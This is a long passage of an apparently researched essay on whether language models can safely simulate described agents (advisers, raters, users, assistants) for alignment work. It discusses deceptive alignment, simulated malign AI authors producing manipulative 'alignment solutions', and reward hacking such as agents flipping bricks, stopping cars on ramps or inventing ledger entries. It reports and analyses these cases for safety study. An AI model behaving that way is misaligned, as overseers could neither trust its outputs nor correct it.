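To predict a more capable agent, a model may need abilities that nobody in its training data had. Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Transcendence*, prove that pure imitation cannot supply them under simple assumptions. Suppose k players contribute equally to the training data, and player i makes move y in position x with probability fᵢ(y | x). The model with the lowest training loss reproduces the average of these distributions, f̄. If R is the average quality of a player's moves, then

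R(f̄) = (1/k) Σ R(fᵢ) ≤ max R(fᵢ)

A perfect imitator that samples its moves from those of human players is as good as the average player, so it cannot be better than the best one. Reinforcement learning can exceed this limit because it rewards winning, whether or not any person would have made the same moves.

Imitation can also exceed the limit if the model always picks its most probable move instead of drawing one at random. Developers control this with a setting called temperature. At a temperature of 1 the model draws from its full distribution, and near 0 it almost always picks the most probable move. Picking the most probable move works like taking a vote among the players. Suppose that in every position, 40 of 100 equally good players find the best move and the other 60 split evenly among ten different mistakes. A model that draws from this distribution finds the best move 40 per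 cent of the time, as each player does, while one that always picks the most popular move finds it every time.

The vote only helps if the players make different mistakes. If 45 out of 100 players make the same mistake, 40 find the best move and 15 do something else, the most popular move is the mistake. The model then plays it every time and does worse than if it had copied the distribution of the players' moves.

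Zhang and colleagues tested the idea by training networks on online chess games between players with ratings up to 1000, 1300 or 1500. At a temperature near 0, the first two networks reached a rating of about 1500, but the third did not surpass the players in its data. They suggest that weak players make varied mistakes that cancel out, while stronger players' moves are more alike, and they found less variety in the 1500 group's games. They add that removing errors in this way is not evidence of new abstract reasoning. They measured how well the networks played, not whether they chose the moves that people rated 1500 would choose, so the networks could match such players in strength without simulating them accurately.

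In *A Taxonomy of Transcendence* (2025), Abreu, Zhang and colleagues reproduced the effect with invented facts. They created 100 artificial experts, each right about 20 per cent of the facts and wrong about the rest in their own way. A language model trained on the experts' writing answered over 80 per cent of questions correctly. Abreu and colleagues describe two other ways for a model to outperform its sources. If people write mostly about what they know, the model can learn law from lawyers and cryptography from cryptographers. It might also combine facts that were known only to different people, such as where someone was born and who governs that town.

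Voting among real language models often fails because they make the same mistakes. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3 per cent of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5 per cent. At least one model had the right answer on 98.4 per cent of questions, but those that failed on a question chose the same wrong option 87 per cent of the time.

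Asking one model repeatedly helps even less. *AI Alignment for Digital Democracy* (2026) simulated a set of voters five times each. Claude gave the same vote in all five runs for over 99 per cent of the voters, and using five runs instead of one did not significantly change the error for the worst-predicted group.

### Advisers and overseers who do not exist

Nobody can measure how accurately a model simulates an ideal adviser, because there is no real behaviour to compare the simulation with. Even an accurate prediction may not be what the designer wants. Hubinger and colleagues point out that a prompt can condition a model only on observations, not on facts. If a document begins "Advice from the wisest person alive", the observation is that somebody wrote this heading. The most probable continuation is the kind of text that usually follows such headings, and ordinary people write most of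 that text. If the text is extraordinary enough, the model may instead infer that an AI system wrote it.

A designer can still partly check a simulated adviser by putting the same dilemma to it in different words and seeing whether the recommendation changes. If the recommendations contradict each other, at least one is wrong. Agreement is only weak evidence that they are right, since the simulated voters were highly consistent and still wrong in systematic ways. A stricter test, suggested by the method of Do and colleagues, is to give the adviser new information. A good adviser should change its recommendation in response to a relevant fact, but not an irrelevant objection.

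Experts can also judge the adviser's reasons. People can often recognise a good argument that they would not have thought of, so this check can work even when the adviser is somewhat more capable than the experts. It becomes less reliable as the reasoning gets harder to follow. Experts may disagree about what a wise person would value, and then their ratings partly measure whether the adviser shares their views.

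A third check uses questions with known answers, such as solved problems or decisions whose outcomes became public after the model's training ended. An adviser who does badly on these is not wise, but one who does well could still fail on questions that nobody can check. In a more informative test, researchers could train a model only on chess games by players rated below 1500, have it predict the moves of a player described as rated 2000, and compare its predictions with real games at that level. This would measure how well a model can use a description to predict agents more capable than those it learned from, at least when the difference in skill is small and the game has clear rules.

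### Predicting another AI system

Predictions about AI systems are easier to check than predictions about ideal advisers, and in one way easier than predictions about people. A researcher can put the same system in the same situation a thousand times and measure how often it takes each action.

The experiments that come closest to a direct test used specialised models. In Namazova and colleagues' test, Centaur predicted a simple learning program better than ordinary Llama did. In another experiment, Monroe and colleagues trained a network to predict the moves of Leela Chess Zero, a chess program that learns by playing against itself. Leela examines hundreds of continuations before each move, but the network had to predict the result of this search in a single step. The network solved 93.5 per cent of 10,000 chess puzzles without any search, compared with 82.1 per cent for an older network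 from the Leela project. Puzzle scores measure how much of Leela's skill the network acquired, and only indirectly how often it predicts Leela's move. Monroe and colleagues note that it is impossible to predict Leela perfectly, because its choices involve chance and many positions have several best moves.

A network can learn to predict a system that uses far more computation than it does if it trains on a huge number of that system's decisions. A language model given only a description of another AI system has a harder task.

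Shared errors might help a model predict a more capable one. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that models often give the same wrong answer, and do so more often when they are accurate or related. Two Llama models, one built on the other, agreed on 97 per cent of the questions that both got wrong. A Google model and a Writer model, with no publicly known connection, agreed on more than 99 per cent of theirs.

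A model could predict another model's answers fairly well by assuming that the other model will answer as it would. Such forecasts should be compared with a baseline that always predicts the correct answer. If a model gets 84 of 100 questions right, the baseline correctly predicts 84 of its answers. A forecaster that gets the same 16 questions wrong, and picks the same wrong option on 14 of them, would match 98 answers by giving its own. If the forecaster knows all the correct answers, it would match only 84, the same as the baseline. To do better, a stronger model has to predict the weaker one's particular mistakes, and models that play schoolchildren are bad at predicting such mistakes.

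## How could simulating a described agent help with alignment?

The most ambitious proposal for using simulated agents in alignment is to simulate researchers and use the work they produce. Its main danger is that the language model may end up predicting another AI system without anyone having asked it to. Developers can also simulate people who rate or test another model, or release an assistant that is itself a described agent.

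| Use | What goes in | What comes out | Who relies on it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated researchers | The start of a document, with evidence of who wrote it and when | Ideas, criticism, experiment designs or whole papers | The people who build and check later AI systems |
| Simulated raters and users | A description of a person, with replies to judge or a task to bring to the model | Ratings, or the user's half of a conversation | Developers deciding how to train a model or whether to release it |
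| The assistant as a described agent | A character sheet or list of principles, in a prompt or in training | Answers and actions | Everyone who uses the assistant |

### Predicting what a camera will record

Hubinger and colleagues compare a language model to a system that predicts what a camera will record. Suppose the camera films a diamond in a vault. If a thief takes the diamond and puts a screen showing its picture in front of the lens, the footage looks the same as if the diamond were still there. So even a perfect forecast of the footage would not reveal whether the diamond is safe. For a language model, the camera is the whole process that turns events into training text. Somebody writes about an event, the text reaches the internet, and a developer collects and filters it.

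A prompt supplies part of the recording, and the model continues it according to what probably led to that part. Hubinger and colleagues call this an observation conditional. The continuation depends on the information the model already has. In their example, the prompt is a report that Evan Hubinger has left the San Francisco Bay Area. A model with little information about him might infer that he is going home to his family, but if it has learned that he grew up in the Bay Area, it might assign a higher probability to an earthquake.

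We can condition a model only on a paper appearing to solve the alignment problem, not on it actually doing so. When Hubinger and colleagues gave a version of GPT-3.5 the title "A full solution to the AI alignment problem", it wrote that there is no single solution. When they added "ARC Technical Report", which refers to an alignment research organisation, it wrote the introduction to a report that claimed to present a solution. They point out that this does not show whether the text is the model's best attempt at a solution.

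Future dates cause a similar problem. A model's training data contains no documents from 2050, but it does contain documents by people pretending to write from the future, so the model may predict another pretence. Another version of GPT-3.5 often classified newspaper articles as inauthentic when they were dated after 2022, but classified the same articles as authentic when they had earlier dates. Developers could attach the true date and web address to every training document, then prompt the model with a future date and the address of a reliable site. This would work only if the model treats such labels as trustworthy.

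Even a prompt that works as intended can produce something useless. If a prompt establishes that researchers have solved alignment, the model is more likely to simulate a world in which the problem was easy, and a solution from that world may not work in ours. Smaller requests largely avoid this. A model can criticise a draft, expand an outline or suggest an experiment from prompts that resemble its training text. Hubinger and colleagues suggest simulating a particular researcher who has slept well and is in a good mood. Simulating many of one person's best working days could be very helpful, even without superhuman ability.

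### Why prediction might be an easier goal to instil

Training might not produce a model with the goal its developers intended. Hubinger and colleagues worry most about deceptive alignment, in which a model has some other goal and behaves well during training because this helps it pursue that goal later. Such a model and an aligned one can behave identically in training, so which one training produces may depend on which is simpler to encode in the network.

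A model that aims to satisfy human preferences and a deceptive model both need detailed knowledge of the world, so which is simpler depends on what else each needs. The first needs a specification of those preferences, which could take a lot of information. The deceptive model can have a very simple goal and work out what the developers want as it goes along, so simplicity favours it. But if the intended goal is only to predict the next token, that goal is also very simple, and the deceptive model loses most of its advantage.

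Two other features of pretraining help. The loss scores one token at a time, so it does not directly reward long-term plans. A deceptive model would need to know that it is a model in training, but knowing this improves a model's predictions only slightly.

This argument is theoretical and depends on a kind of simplicity that nobody can yet measure. Hubinger and colleagues also describe gaps in the argument. A predictor needs some rule for what counts as its camera in new circumstances. The simplest rule may be to consider every possible source of the data, including a simulation run by a future AI. An AI that ran many such simulations could then influence the model's predictions. To predict people who plan, a model also needs some capacity for long-term planning, which later training might turn to other purposes. Hubinger and colleagues still consider prediction the easiest goal of this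 kind to train into a model, but they would like to confirm the result by inspecting the network.

### When the likeliest author is an AI

A model that only predicts can still produce dangerous text if it predicts what a dangerous author would write. Hubinger and colleagues use chess as an example. In 1990, the players of an exceptionally strong game were probably human, but by 2022 they were almost certainly computers. As AI systems improve, the excellence of a piece of research may likewise become evidence that an AI wrote it.

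Bayes' rule shows how strong this evidence can be:

P(AI | text) / P(human | text) = [P(AI) / P(human)] × [P(text | AI) / P(text | human)]

Asking a language model for better work changes whom it simulates. Suppose that 1 per cent of the candidate authors are AIs and that an AI is 1,000 times more likely than a human to write a brilliant text. The odds that an AI wrote a given brilliant text are then (0.01 / 0.99) × 1,000, or about 10 to 1, which is a probability of about 91 per cent. For an ordinary text that an AI and a human are equally likely to write, the probability stays at 1 per cent.

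The risk also depends on how many of those AIs are malign. If a tenth of them would use the text to mislead its readers, about 9 per cent of the model's brilliant texts would come from simulated malign AIs. Hubinger and colleagues give the example of an "alignment solution" that a deceptive AI wrote to manipulate whoever asked for it. A model can imitate such an AI even if the training data contains none, because it can infer that one might exist. A model less capable than the malign AI it imitates would still be a bad source of advice, as would a human researcher who tried hard to write what a malign superintelligence would write.

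They saw a harmless hint of this when GPT-3.5 wrote them an article about the future of AI and credited it at the end to "an AI writer". When they asked for the author at the start instead, the model named someone called Sophia. This is a single example, and the developers' tuning may have made the model more likely to describe itself as an AI.

### Remedies and their weaknesses

Many of the remedies Hubinger and colleagues discuss are meant to lower the starting probability that the author is an AI. If only one candidate author in 100,000 were an AI, the 91 per cent chance in the example would fall to about 1 per cent.

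Developers could remove AI-written text from the training data, hoping the model learns never to predict such text. But the filter would have to be nearly perfect, and a malign AI could also persuade people to write what it wants. Developers could instead train only on text from before capable AI systems existed, but that would discard a lot of useful data. If they keep the recent data and prompt the model with an invented past, the model may treat the prompt as fiction because the recent data contradicts it.

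A prompt could also describe a world in which AI progress has stopped, for example because a war or natural disaster has destroyed chip factories. But an AI that can fake any evidence, including news of the disaster, might already exist. Suppose the model gives the existence of such an AI a probability of 1 in 10,000, and gives human researchers a probability of 1 in 1,000,000 of producing the requested work. If the AI would certainly fake whatever the prompt contains, it is 100 times as likely an explanation as the human researchers. Describing more disasters does not help, because each one makes the human explanation even less likely. The prompt therefore has to request work that people could plausibly have produced.

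Splitting a large project into small, plausible pieces helps somewhat. But the pieces have to be independent, because a prompt that contains a year's worth of research completed overnight is again evidence of an AI author. The risk also accumulates with each run. If each run has an independent probability p of simulating a malign author, then on average about one in every 1/p runs will simulate one.

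With other remedies, researchers accept that the author may be an AI. They could write a prompt describing a world in which developers build AI systems by a safe method, but they would need some idea of what that method is, and if they already had a good one, they could use it directly. They could also ask the model how best to condition it. People are more likely to work that out than to solve alignment completely, but researchers would still need a reason to trust the answer. They could also accept only proofs that a computer can check. This works much better for mathematics than for advice on training an AI system, which nobody knows how to verify formally.

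The last remedy is to ask the model for less ambitious work. Hubinger and colleagues think careful prompting might safely elicit anything that a group of very capable people could do in ideal conditions over perhaps five years. Beyond that level, they expect the model to predict what an AI would write, however good the prompt is. They hope that work below this level would be enough to help align the next, more capable models. This remedy also requires everyone with access to a powerful predictor to be careful, because a less cautious user could ask the same model for something far more ambitious.

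### Simulated raters

The second use, in which developers ask a model to judge another model's replies as a person would, is already common. When the rules are clear, such judges do about as well as people. In *EUDAIMONIA* (2026), six people and a model judge assessed whether 90 replies broke a specified rule. The judge agreed with people 86.7 per cent of the time, while people agreed with each other 88.9 per cent.

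Model judges can agree with people more often than people agree with each other. *Persona-Guided LLM Agents for Task-Oriented Dialogue* (2026) asked people which of two customer-service systems a user would find more satisfying. Two model judges matched the human ratings 59.0 per cent of the time on average, while the human raters matched each other 47.4 per cent of the time. This doesn't show that the models are better judges, because people's ratings vary partly by chance, and a more consistent judge can match them more often than they match each other. The model judges also called ties less often, for 0.6 and 7.4 per cent of the pairs, compared with 22 per cent of the human ratings.

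Some comparisons between models and people favour the model. Researchers often measure a model's agreement with the median of several human ratings, which smooths out individual errors, but measure people's agreement with each other one pair at a time. In *When Agreement Hides Disagreement*, He, Shan and colleagues (2026) made the comparison fairer by measuring how well each person agreed with the median of the other raters. On all three kinds of ratings they used (code summaries, messages explaining code changes, and code readability), the best model judges from the original studies did worse overall than this human baseline. Claude Opus 4.8, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.5 were not consistently better than those earlier judges.

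They also explain why models can seem to beat people on the most disputed items. Picking items on which certain people disagreed makes those people look unreliable, whoever they are compared with. GPT-4-turbo seemed to beat the human raters at judging whether a summary covered the content of the code, but when one rater was taken out of the group and treated as the judge, that person seemed to beat the rest too.

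A developer who wants to know how different people would judge a reply has to simulate individual raters, which is harder. *PERSONAJUDGE* (He, Qi and colleagues, 2026) asked 32 trained annotators to choose the more helpful or more harmless of two replies, or to say that neither was better. A model was then given up to eight of one person's earlier choices and asked to predict others. The recommended set-up, which included the person's spoken reasons, was right 58 per cent of the time on harmlessness and 56 per cent on helpfulness. Without any information about the person, the same model scored 48 and 50 per cent.

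However, the predictions were not significantly better, on average across all set-ups, than always guessing the person's most common choice. When an annotator disagreed with the majority, the model was right about 36 per cent of the time, hardly better than a random guess among three options. The models were from 2025 or earlier, so newer ones may do better.

Using several models as a panel does not solve this. *Plausible but Not Valid* (2026) found that models playing survey respondents resembled each other so closely that pooling them added much less diversity than their differences in wording suggested. The pooled answers scored worse than those of any single model. As with surveys, a developer who needs to know how opinion is divided should probably ask one model to estimate the whole distribution. Work by Meister and colleagues, cited in *From Fallback to Frontline* (2026), supports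 this.

### Simulated users

A simulated user talks to the model being tested instead of rating its replies. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (Zhou, Sun and colleagues, 2026) compared 451 people playing customers in 165 airline and shopping tasks with 31 simulated users given the same tasks and the same customer-service agent. The agent succeeded in 63.6 per cent of the tasks with people and in up to 77.8 per cent with simulated users. Most of the general-purpose models that simulated customers made the tasks easier for the agent than people did.

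The simulated customers were too cooperative. When GPT-4o played the customer, 49 per cent of its messages were polite and 1 per cent were short, compared with 15 per cent and 29 per cent for people. Real customers left out details that the agent then had to ask for, and they complained more openly. On a 0-to-100 index of similarity to human users, the best simulated user scored 76.0, while separate groups of people scored 92.7 when compared with each other. Telling one model how real customers behave made some of its habits more human but lowered its overall score from 70.9 to 64.6.

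Simulated users also gave overly generous ratings. GPT-5.1 rated the agent's resemblance to a human 1.11 points higher than people did, more than half the range of the scale. Automatic checks cannot simply replace these ratings. People judged that 70.6 per cent of the conversations marked as failures by the benchmark's own check were successful. Part of this gap may arise because customers could not see whether the agent had changed the right records, so the human verdicts are also imperfect.

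The size of the error depends on who the real users are. *Lost in Simulation* (Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues, 2026) compared simulated users with people in the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria. Changing the model that played the user moved the agent's success rate by up to 9 percentage points. Simulated users matched speakers of Indian English and African American Vernacular English least well. Simulated users also made moderately difficult tasks look too easy and the hardest ones too hard, so a developer cannot correct the results by subtracting a fixed amount.

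Developers also train assistants on conversations with simulated users, which can teach an assistant to suit the simulated users rather than real people. In *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants*, Suh, Raj and colleagues (2026) trained copies of a small assistant by reinforcement learning, changing only the simulated user. One simulated user was a model told to play a person, and another was the same model fine-tuned on real users' messages. In a study with 283 people, the assistant trained with the role-playing model won 50.6 per cent of comparisons against the untrained assistant, so the training had no detectable benefit. The assistant trained with the fine-tuned model won 58.1 per cent.

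The problem was hard to notice when the assistants were tested with the role-playing user that the first assistant had trained with. The first assistant scored 88.5 out of 100, and the second scored 88.7. With the fine-tuned user, the first scored 72.9 and the second scored 82.5. Testing an assistant with a simulated user it has not trained with can therefore reveal some of the overfitting before involving real people. Using a larger model for the fine-tuned user improved the resulting assistant further, but using a larger model for the role-playing user made no significant difference.

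Fine-tuning on real messages does not always help. Naous and colleagues' UserLM-8b scored only 62.0 on Zhou and colleagues' index. Zhou and colleagues think it had trouble following the detailed instructions for each task. It had learned from open-ended chats, which are close to what Suh and colleagues tested but quite different from conversations about rebooking a flight. The real messages probably have to come from conversations similar to the ones the model will simulate.

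These errors mostly make safety tests too easy, because an assistant that behaves well with patient, cooperative users may not do so with confused, angry or hostile ones. Wu and Shi's results on malice suggest that developers who want to simulate an attacker should also state the attacker's motives.

### Making the assistant the described agent

In the third use, the described agent is the product itself, so no separate simulation is needed. A developer describes how a good assistant would act and has the model act that way, either by putting the description in every prompt or by training the character into the model, which is called character training. Developers hope that a description of a whole character will cover situations that a list of rules or a reward leaves out.

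This conflicts with Hubinger and colleagues' advice to simulate only humans. A model that predicts a helpful human will say it is human when a user asks, which is misleading and may be illegal. They suggest simulating a human who pretends to be an AI, or having a second model rewrite the human's answers as if an AI had given them. Both approaches make the prompt stranger, and a strange prompt could lead the model to predict an AI. If the description calls for a helpful AI, as developers' descriptions usually do, what the model has learned about how AI systems behave becomes part of the character.

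### Does reinforcement learning leave a predictor?

Critics object that these proposals describe base models, whereas the models people use have had extensive reinforcement learning, including training on reasoning and on long tasks with tools. If this training turns the model into an agent that pursues reward, changing the description may change how the model talks but not its goals.

Hubinger and colleagues describe two ways in which training could stop a base model from simulating a helpful person. First, the model simulates such a person using some machinery for planning along with much else about that person, and training that rewards only helpful results could keep the planning and drop the rest. Second, a prompt supplies the description of the person, but training has to store that description in the network. If the description is complicated, storing some other goal and working out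 what earns reward might be simpler.

Defenders reply that reinforcement learning may itself be a form of conditioning. The mathematical basis is a result by Korbak and colleagues, which Hubinger and colleagues discuss. Developers often subtract a penalty when the trained model π moves away from the original model π₀, so that training maximises

E[r(x)] − β D(π‖π₀)

Here r(x) is the reward for output x, D is the divergence between the two models' distributions, and β is the strength of the penalty. The best possible solution is

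π(x) ∝ π₀(x) exp(r(x)/β)

This has the form of Bayes' rule, with the original model as the prior and the reward as the evidence. Suppose a base model gives a curt reply 90 per cent of the time and a patient one 10 per cent of the time, and a rater would call the curt reply helpful with probability 0.1 and the patient one with probability 0.9. If the reward is the logarithm of that probability and β is 1, the two replies get equal weights (0.9 × 0.1 and 0.1 × 0.9), so the trained model gives each half the time. This is the base model's distribution conditioned on the rater finding the reply helpful. If β is 0.5, the reward counts twice as much and the patient reply's share rises to 90 per cent. With no penalty, the model would always give the patient reply.

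The result describes only the outputs of the best possible solution, which real training may not reach. It does not establish how the network produces those outputs or how it would behave in situations that training did not cover. Hubinger and colleagues call it plausible but uncertain that such training yields a conditioned predictor. Their confidence rests partly on the fact that developers in 2023 used most of their computing power for pretraining, and this argument weakens as reinforcement learning's share grows.

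Later evidence is mixed. Marks and colleagues argue that post-training mainly refines one character, the Assistant, which supports the defenders. Binz and colleagues found that post-training made models worse at predicting people, but conditioning would also change a model's predictions, so this finding alone does not settle the matter. The defenders have a harder time explaining why tuned models keep the Assistant's habits when they play somebody else, since a good predictor given a description of an impatient customer should predict impatient behavior.

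Even if the defenders are right, developers who train with rewards do not choose the description directly. Hubinger and colleagues point out that rewarding helpful replies could condition the model on "a very helpful AI" or on "an AI pretending to be helpful". Both would earn the same reward in training but could act very differently after deployment.

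## Does describing an agent avoid the errors of specifying a reward?

Developers who reward good replies control only indirectly which character they get, whereas someone writing a prompt chooses every word of the description. Suppose a company wants an AI system to reconcile its accounts, which means finding the ledger entry that explains each payment on the bank statement. Its developers train an agent by reinforcement learning and give it one point for every payment with a matching entry. Some payments have no entry because somebody lost a receipt or made a mistake. The agent learns to invent entries for these payments, so every payment has a match but the books are false.

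The developers could instead tell a language model to act as a careful accountant. Careful accountants don't invent entries, so the model would list the payments it couldn't explain and ask about them. The developers wouldn't have to define a false entry or decide how many points to deduct for one.

### Three kinds of reward misspecification

Reward misspecification is a gap between the reward designers give an agent and what they want from it. The reward they give is called a proxy because it stands in for a true reward that they cannot easily measure or write down. *The Effects of Reward Misspecification* (Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt, 2022) distinguishes three kinds of error and illustrates them with traffic control. The last column of the table applies these distinctions to the ledger.

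| Error | Traffic | Ledger |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong weights: the reward covers the right things but misjudges their importance | The designers want short journeys and low emissions, but penalise hard acceleration too little | The penalty for a false entry is too small |
| Wrong concept: the reward measures something else in place of the goal | Average speed replaces journey time | Matched entries replace accurate ones |
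| Wrong scope: the reward covers only part of what matters | The city monitors only highways, which pushes congestion onto local streets | Auditors check only the main account, so false entries move to the others |

Wrong weights can be hard to spot. Suppose an agent earns one point for each match and loses five whenever an auditor finds a false entry. If auditors find one false entry in ten, a false entry still earns the agent half a point on average (1 − 0.1 × 5). The penalty would have to exceed ten points for false entries to lose points on average.

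Pan and colleagues tried nine misspecified rewards in four simulated tasks: directing traffic, responding to a pandemic, giving insulin and playing an Atari game. Five of the rewards led to behaviour that scored badly on the true reward. In one traffic task, the agent controlled some of the cars joining a highway, and its reward was the average speed of all the cars. Agents with smaller networks merged their cars, which slowed the others slightly. Agents with larger networks stopped their cars on the ramp, so nobody on the highway had to brake. Average speed rose, but so did average journey time, because the cars on the ramp were stuck.

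More capable agents often earned a higher proxy reward and a lower true reward, and in four cases the change was sudden. The two rewards were strongly correlated in most tasks, so a designer who compared them on ordinary behaviour would have had little warning.

### The argument for descriptions

The case for the described accountant has three premises and a conclusion:

1. A model trained on human text already has the concept of an honest accountant.
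2. A few words can pick out that concept.
3. Given those words, the model will act as an honest accountant would.
4. So nobody needs to write a formula for honesty.

The philosophers Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini (2023) give the fullest version of this argument in *Language Agents Reduce the Risk of Existential Catastrophe*. They use "language agent" to mean a program that repeatedly calls a language model and stores the agent's goals, beliefs and plans as ordinary sentences. The model reads these sentences, summarises what has happened and writes the next plan. In Smallville, a simulated town of such agents, a character named Sam Moore, whose goal was to run in a local election, spent the day winning over his neighbours.

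They contrast this design with two well-known failures of reinforcement learning. Researchers who wanted an agent to stack a red Lego brick on a blue one rewarded it for the height of the red brick's underside, and the agent flipped the brick over instead. In the boat-racing game CoastRunners, an agent that earned points for hitting targets along the course circled in a lagoon, hitting the same ones repeatedly. A language agent with the instruction "Try to win the race" has no reason to do this, because its language model interprets "race" in the ordinary sense.

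Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini argue that descriptions also help with goal misgeneralisation, in which an agent learns the wrong goal from a correct reward. One agent learned to open chests in a place with many chests and few keys. When it moved to a place with many keys and few chests, it collected keys it had no use for. Training could not separate the goal of opening chests from the goal of collecting keys well, but a designer can write that keys are only for opening chests. Similarly, an agent rewarded for honest ledgers might learn to make ledgers balance, because honest ledgers usually do.

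Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini start from Carlsmith's estimate of a roughly 10 per cent chance of existential catastrophe through loss of control, if AI reaches human-level generality. They suggest that language agents would lower this to between 0.05 and 1.9 per cent. That range depends on their own judgement of how much easier alignment becomes, so it adds little to their argument.

The argument's weakest claim is that language agents bypass reward misspecification altogether. This is true of the instruction, but the model that interprets it has usually learned from rewards. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini mention that models trained on human approval adjust their answers to what they expect the user to think. When told to act as an accountant, such a model may play one who agrees with whoever is asking.

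They also consider whether the language model could have a goal of its own and work it into the agent's plans. They think this is unlikely, because nobody tells the model that its output controls an agent, its parameters do not change during use, and it would have to store any long-term scheme in files that people can read. The first reason is much weaker since 2023, because developers now train models specifically for long tasks with tools, and prompts routinely list the tools the model controls. Readable files are still an advantage, but only if the model acts on what is written in them.

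### What the description leaves open

On 4 January, a manager asks the AI accountant to date an invoice 28 December so that the sale counts towards last year's target. The AI is described as a "careful accountant", with no mention of managers or invoices. A good accountant would ask when the goods were delivered, because the right response depends on the answer. If the customer received them in December, the sale belongs in last year's accounts, although the invoice should still carry its true date. If the goods are still in the warehouse, the manager is asking for a false record.

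The model has to fill this gap from its training text, which includes professional codes that forbid backdating, reports of accountants who did it anyway, and office emails in which people comply without objecting. The word "careful" fits both people who are careful about the truth and people who are careful to do as they are told. As with Maria, the model should divide its probability between both kinds, so it will sometimes agree to the false date. Adding a sentence to the description that forbids false dates would deal with this request, but not with a later request to hold back an expense.

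*Alignment of Language Agents* (Kenton, Everitt and colleagues, 2021) defines misspecification broadly enough to cover this case. It counts everything a designer supplies as specification, including the training data, the training method and any assumptions about situations that training did not cover. On that definition, the description of the accountant is a specification, and so is the text from which the model learned what "careful" means.

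*What Prompts Don't Say* (Yang, Shi and colleagues, 2025) measured how well models fill such gaps. The researchers collected 60 plausible requirements for three tasks: explaining code, giving travel advice and writing product descriptions. Each prompt stated half of the requirements for its task, and the researchers checked whether the output also met the other half. In 41.1 per cent of cases, a model met an unstated requirement at least 98 per cent of the time. The figure was 70.7 per cent for requirements about format, but 22.9 per cent for conditional requirements, which apply only in certain circumstances. For example, a traveller needs a warning about the weather only in some places and seasons. The rule against backdating is also conditional, since it matters only when somebody asks.

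The guesses were also unstable. When developers replaced a model with a newer version, performance dropped by more than 20 per cent on 5.9 per cent of unstated requirements, nearly twice the rate for stated ones. Performance also fell by up to 19 per cent as prompts grew to include 19 requirements, so writing everything down did not solve the problem. Developers also tended to write down requirements that did not need stating, as models already met 65.2 per cent of those in real developers' prompts without being told. The models date from 2025 or earlier, and stronger models guessed better, so newer ones probably miss fewer unstated requirements.

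A model could ask a question instead of guessing, as the good accountant would, but models often don't. *Wrong with Confidence* (2026) tested five models on questions after removing the words that identified what each question was about. The models asked for clarification or declined to answer only 33.7 per cent of the time. In 469 cases, a model answered both the complete and the incomplete version of a question. In 97 of these it was right only on the complete version, and in 20 only on the incomplete one.

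Designers leave things out of descriptions just as they leave them out of rewards, but the consequences differ. When a reward is incomplete, an agent that maximises it does whatever earns the most points, which may be something no person would think of doing. A model acting from an incomplete description does what the person described would typically do. That can include misconduct, such as an accountant backdating an invoice to please a manager, but this kind of failure is familiar and auditors know how to look for it. This is the best reason to prefer a description, and it depends on the model continuing to do what is typical.

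### Three requirements

Even a complete description would not be enough. The forum post *Inner Misalignment in "Simulator" LLMs* argues that simulated characters bring new alignment problems without removing the old ones. In one of its examples, a company wants an assistant that always tells the truth, but rewards answers that look truthful to a hurried rater, and gets a flatterer. The post divides the possible failures into four types, and a reader's comment underneath reorganises them into three requirements:

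- the description picks out the intended agent;
- the model simulates that agent faithfully;
- the agent would do good if simulated.

Suppose the AI accountant backdates the invoice although the goods are still in the warehouse. The description may fit obedient accountants as well as honest ones, in which case the developer should rewrite it. Or the description may be clear but the model keeps the Assistant persona's habit of doing what users ask, so the developer needs a different model or further training. The developer may also have described a real accountant they admire who would have given in to the manager. The simulation would then be accurate, but of the wrong person. To find out which happened, the developer could put the request to the real accountant, then ask the model both to predict that person's answer and to respond as that person. If the model predicted the answer correctly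 but responded differently, that would suggest the simulation failed.

A description specifies an agent only through what the model infers from it. A base model that sees the question "How do we solve world hunger?" may continue with a list of similar questions, because such questions often appear in lists. Descriptions of extraordinary people are riskier, since the model may infer that the extraordinary work has a malign author. A commenter on Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini's paper points out that people have beliefs and desires they have never put into words, while a language agent gets only those that somebody wrote down. The model can supply some of the rest from what it knows about people, but then the specification again includes the model's guesses.

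A model may fail to simulate the described agent faithfully. The forum post's main concern is deceptive alignment, which it pictures as a scheming demon named Azazel inside the network. Every character would look right until people came to rely on the model, so describing the agent more carefully would not help.

Several readers doubted that training on prediction would produce such a thing. One argued from simplicity, as Hubinger and colleagues do. Another pointed to evidence that a network's intermediate states are already close to predictions of the next token, which leaves little room for a separate process that decides what to output. A defender of the worry replied that the decision could happen earlier in the network, and that future designs powerful enough to do original research might work differently. The objections are fairly persuasive for pure predictors but apply less to models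 after long reinforcement learning, and one of the sceptics conceded that the classic worry fits an agent trained to act in the real world.

**Choosing an agent who would do good.** The argument for descriptions doesn't guarantee that the described agent is a good one to have. People have their own goals, and an accountant is honest partly because of auditors, colleagues and the fear of losing a licence. A simulation of that accountant may handle ten thousand ledgers at once without any of these restraints. An employer could also describe a skilled fraudster. A critic named Yum argues that systems that are easier to align are also easier for malicious people to use. In reply, Kirk-Giannini shares many of Yum's concerns and stresses that the case for language agents is about the risk of losing control of an AI system. Because the employer writes the description, protection against a dishonest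 employer has to come from something else.

### Searching for the highest score

Developers often have a model write many answers and use the one that scores highest. This can bring back the errors that the description avoided. Suppose the simulated accountant is honest in 99 per cent of its drafts and invents an entry in the other 1 per cent. The company scores each draft by the share of payments that have a match, so a draft with invented entries beats an honest one. If the company generates n drafts and keeps the best, the probability that it keeps a false ledger is

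1 − 0.99ⁿ

This chance is 1 per cent for a single draft, 63 per cent for 100 drafts and over 99 per cent for 500. The description and the model are the same throughout, so the search alone turns a rare lapse into the usual result. It selects the draft that scores best, rather than one that a careful accountant would typically write.

Reinforcement learning has a similar effect if it rewards the drafts with the highest scores, and then the lapse becomes part of the model. Pan and colleagues found that stronger optimisation often lowered the true reward in simulated traffic and similar tasks, but they also cite a case with text. Stiennon and colleagues trained a model to write summaries that scored highly under a learned model of human ratings. When they optimised too far for this score, people judged the summaries to be worse.

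A company can limit the damage by using the score only to discard bad drafts. If it rejects the lower-scoring half and picks at random from the rest, the share of false ledgers can at most double, from 1 to 2 per cent. Picking at random from the top-scoring tenth could raise it to 10 per cent. Stricter selection makes the outcome depend more on the score and less on the described accountant.

### Does understanding human values settle the old worry?

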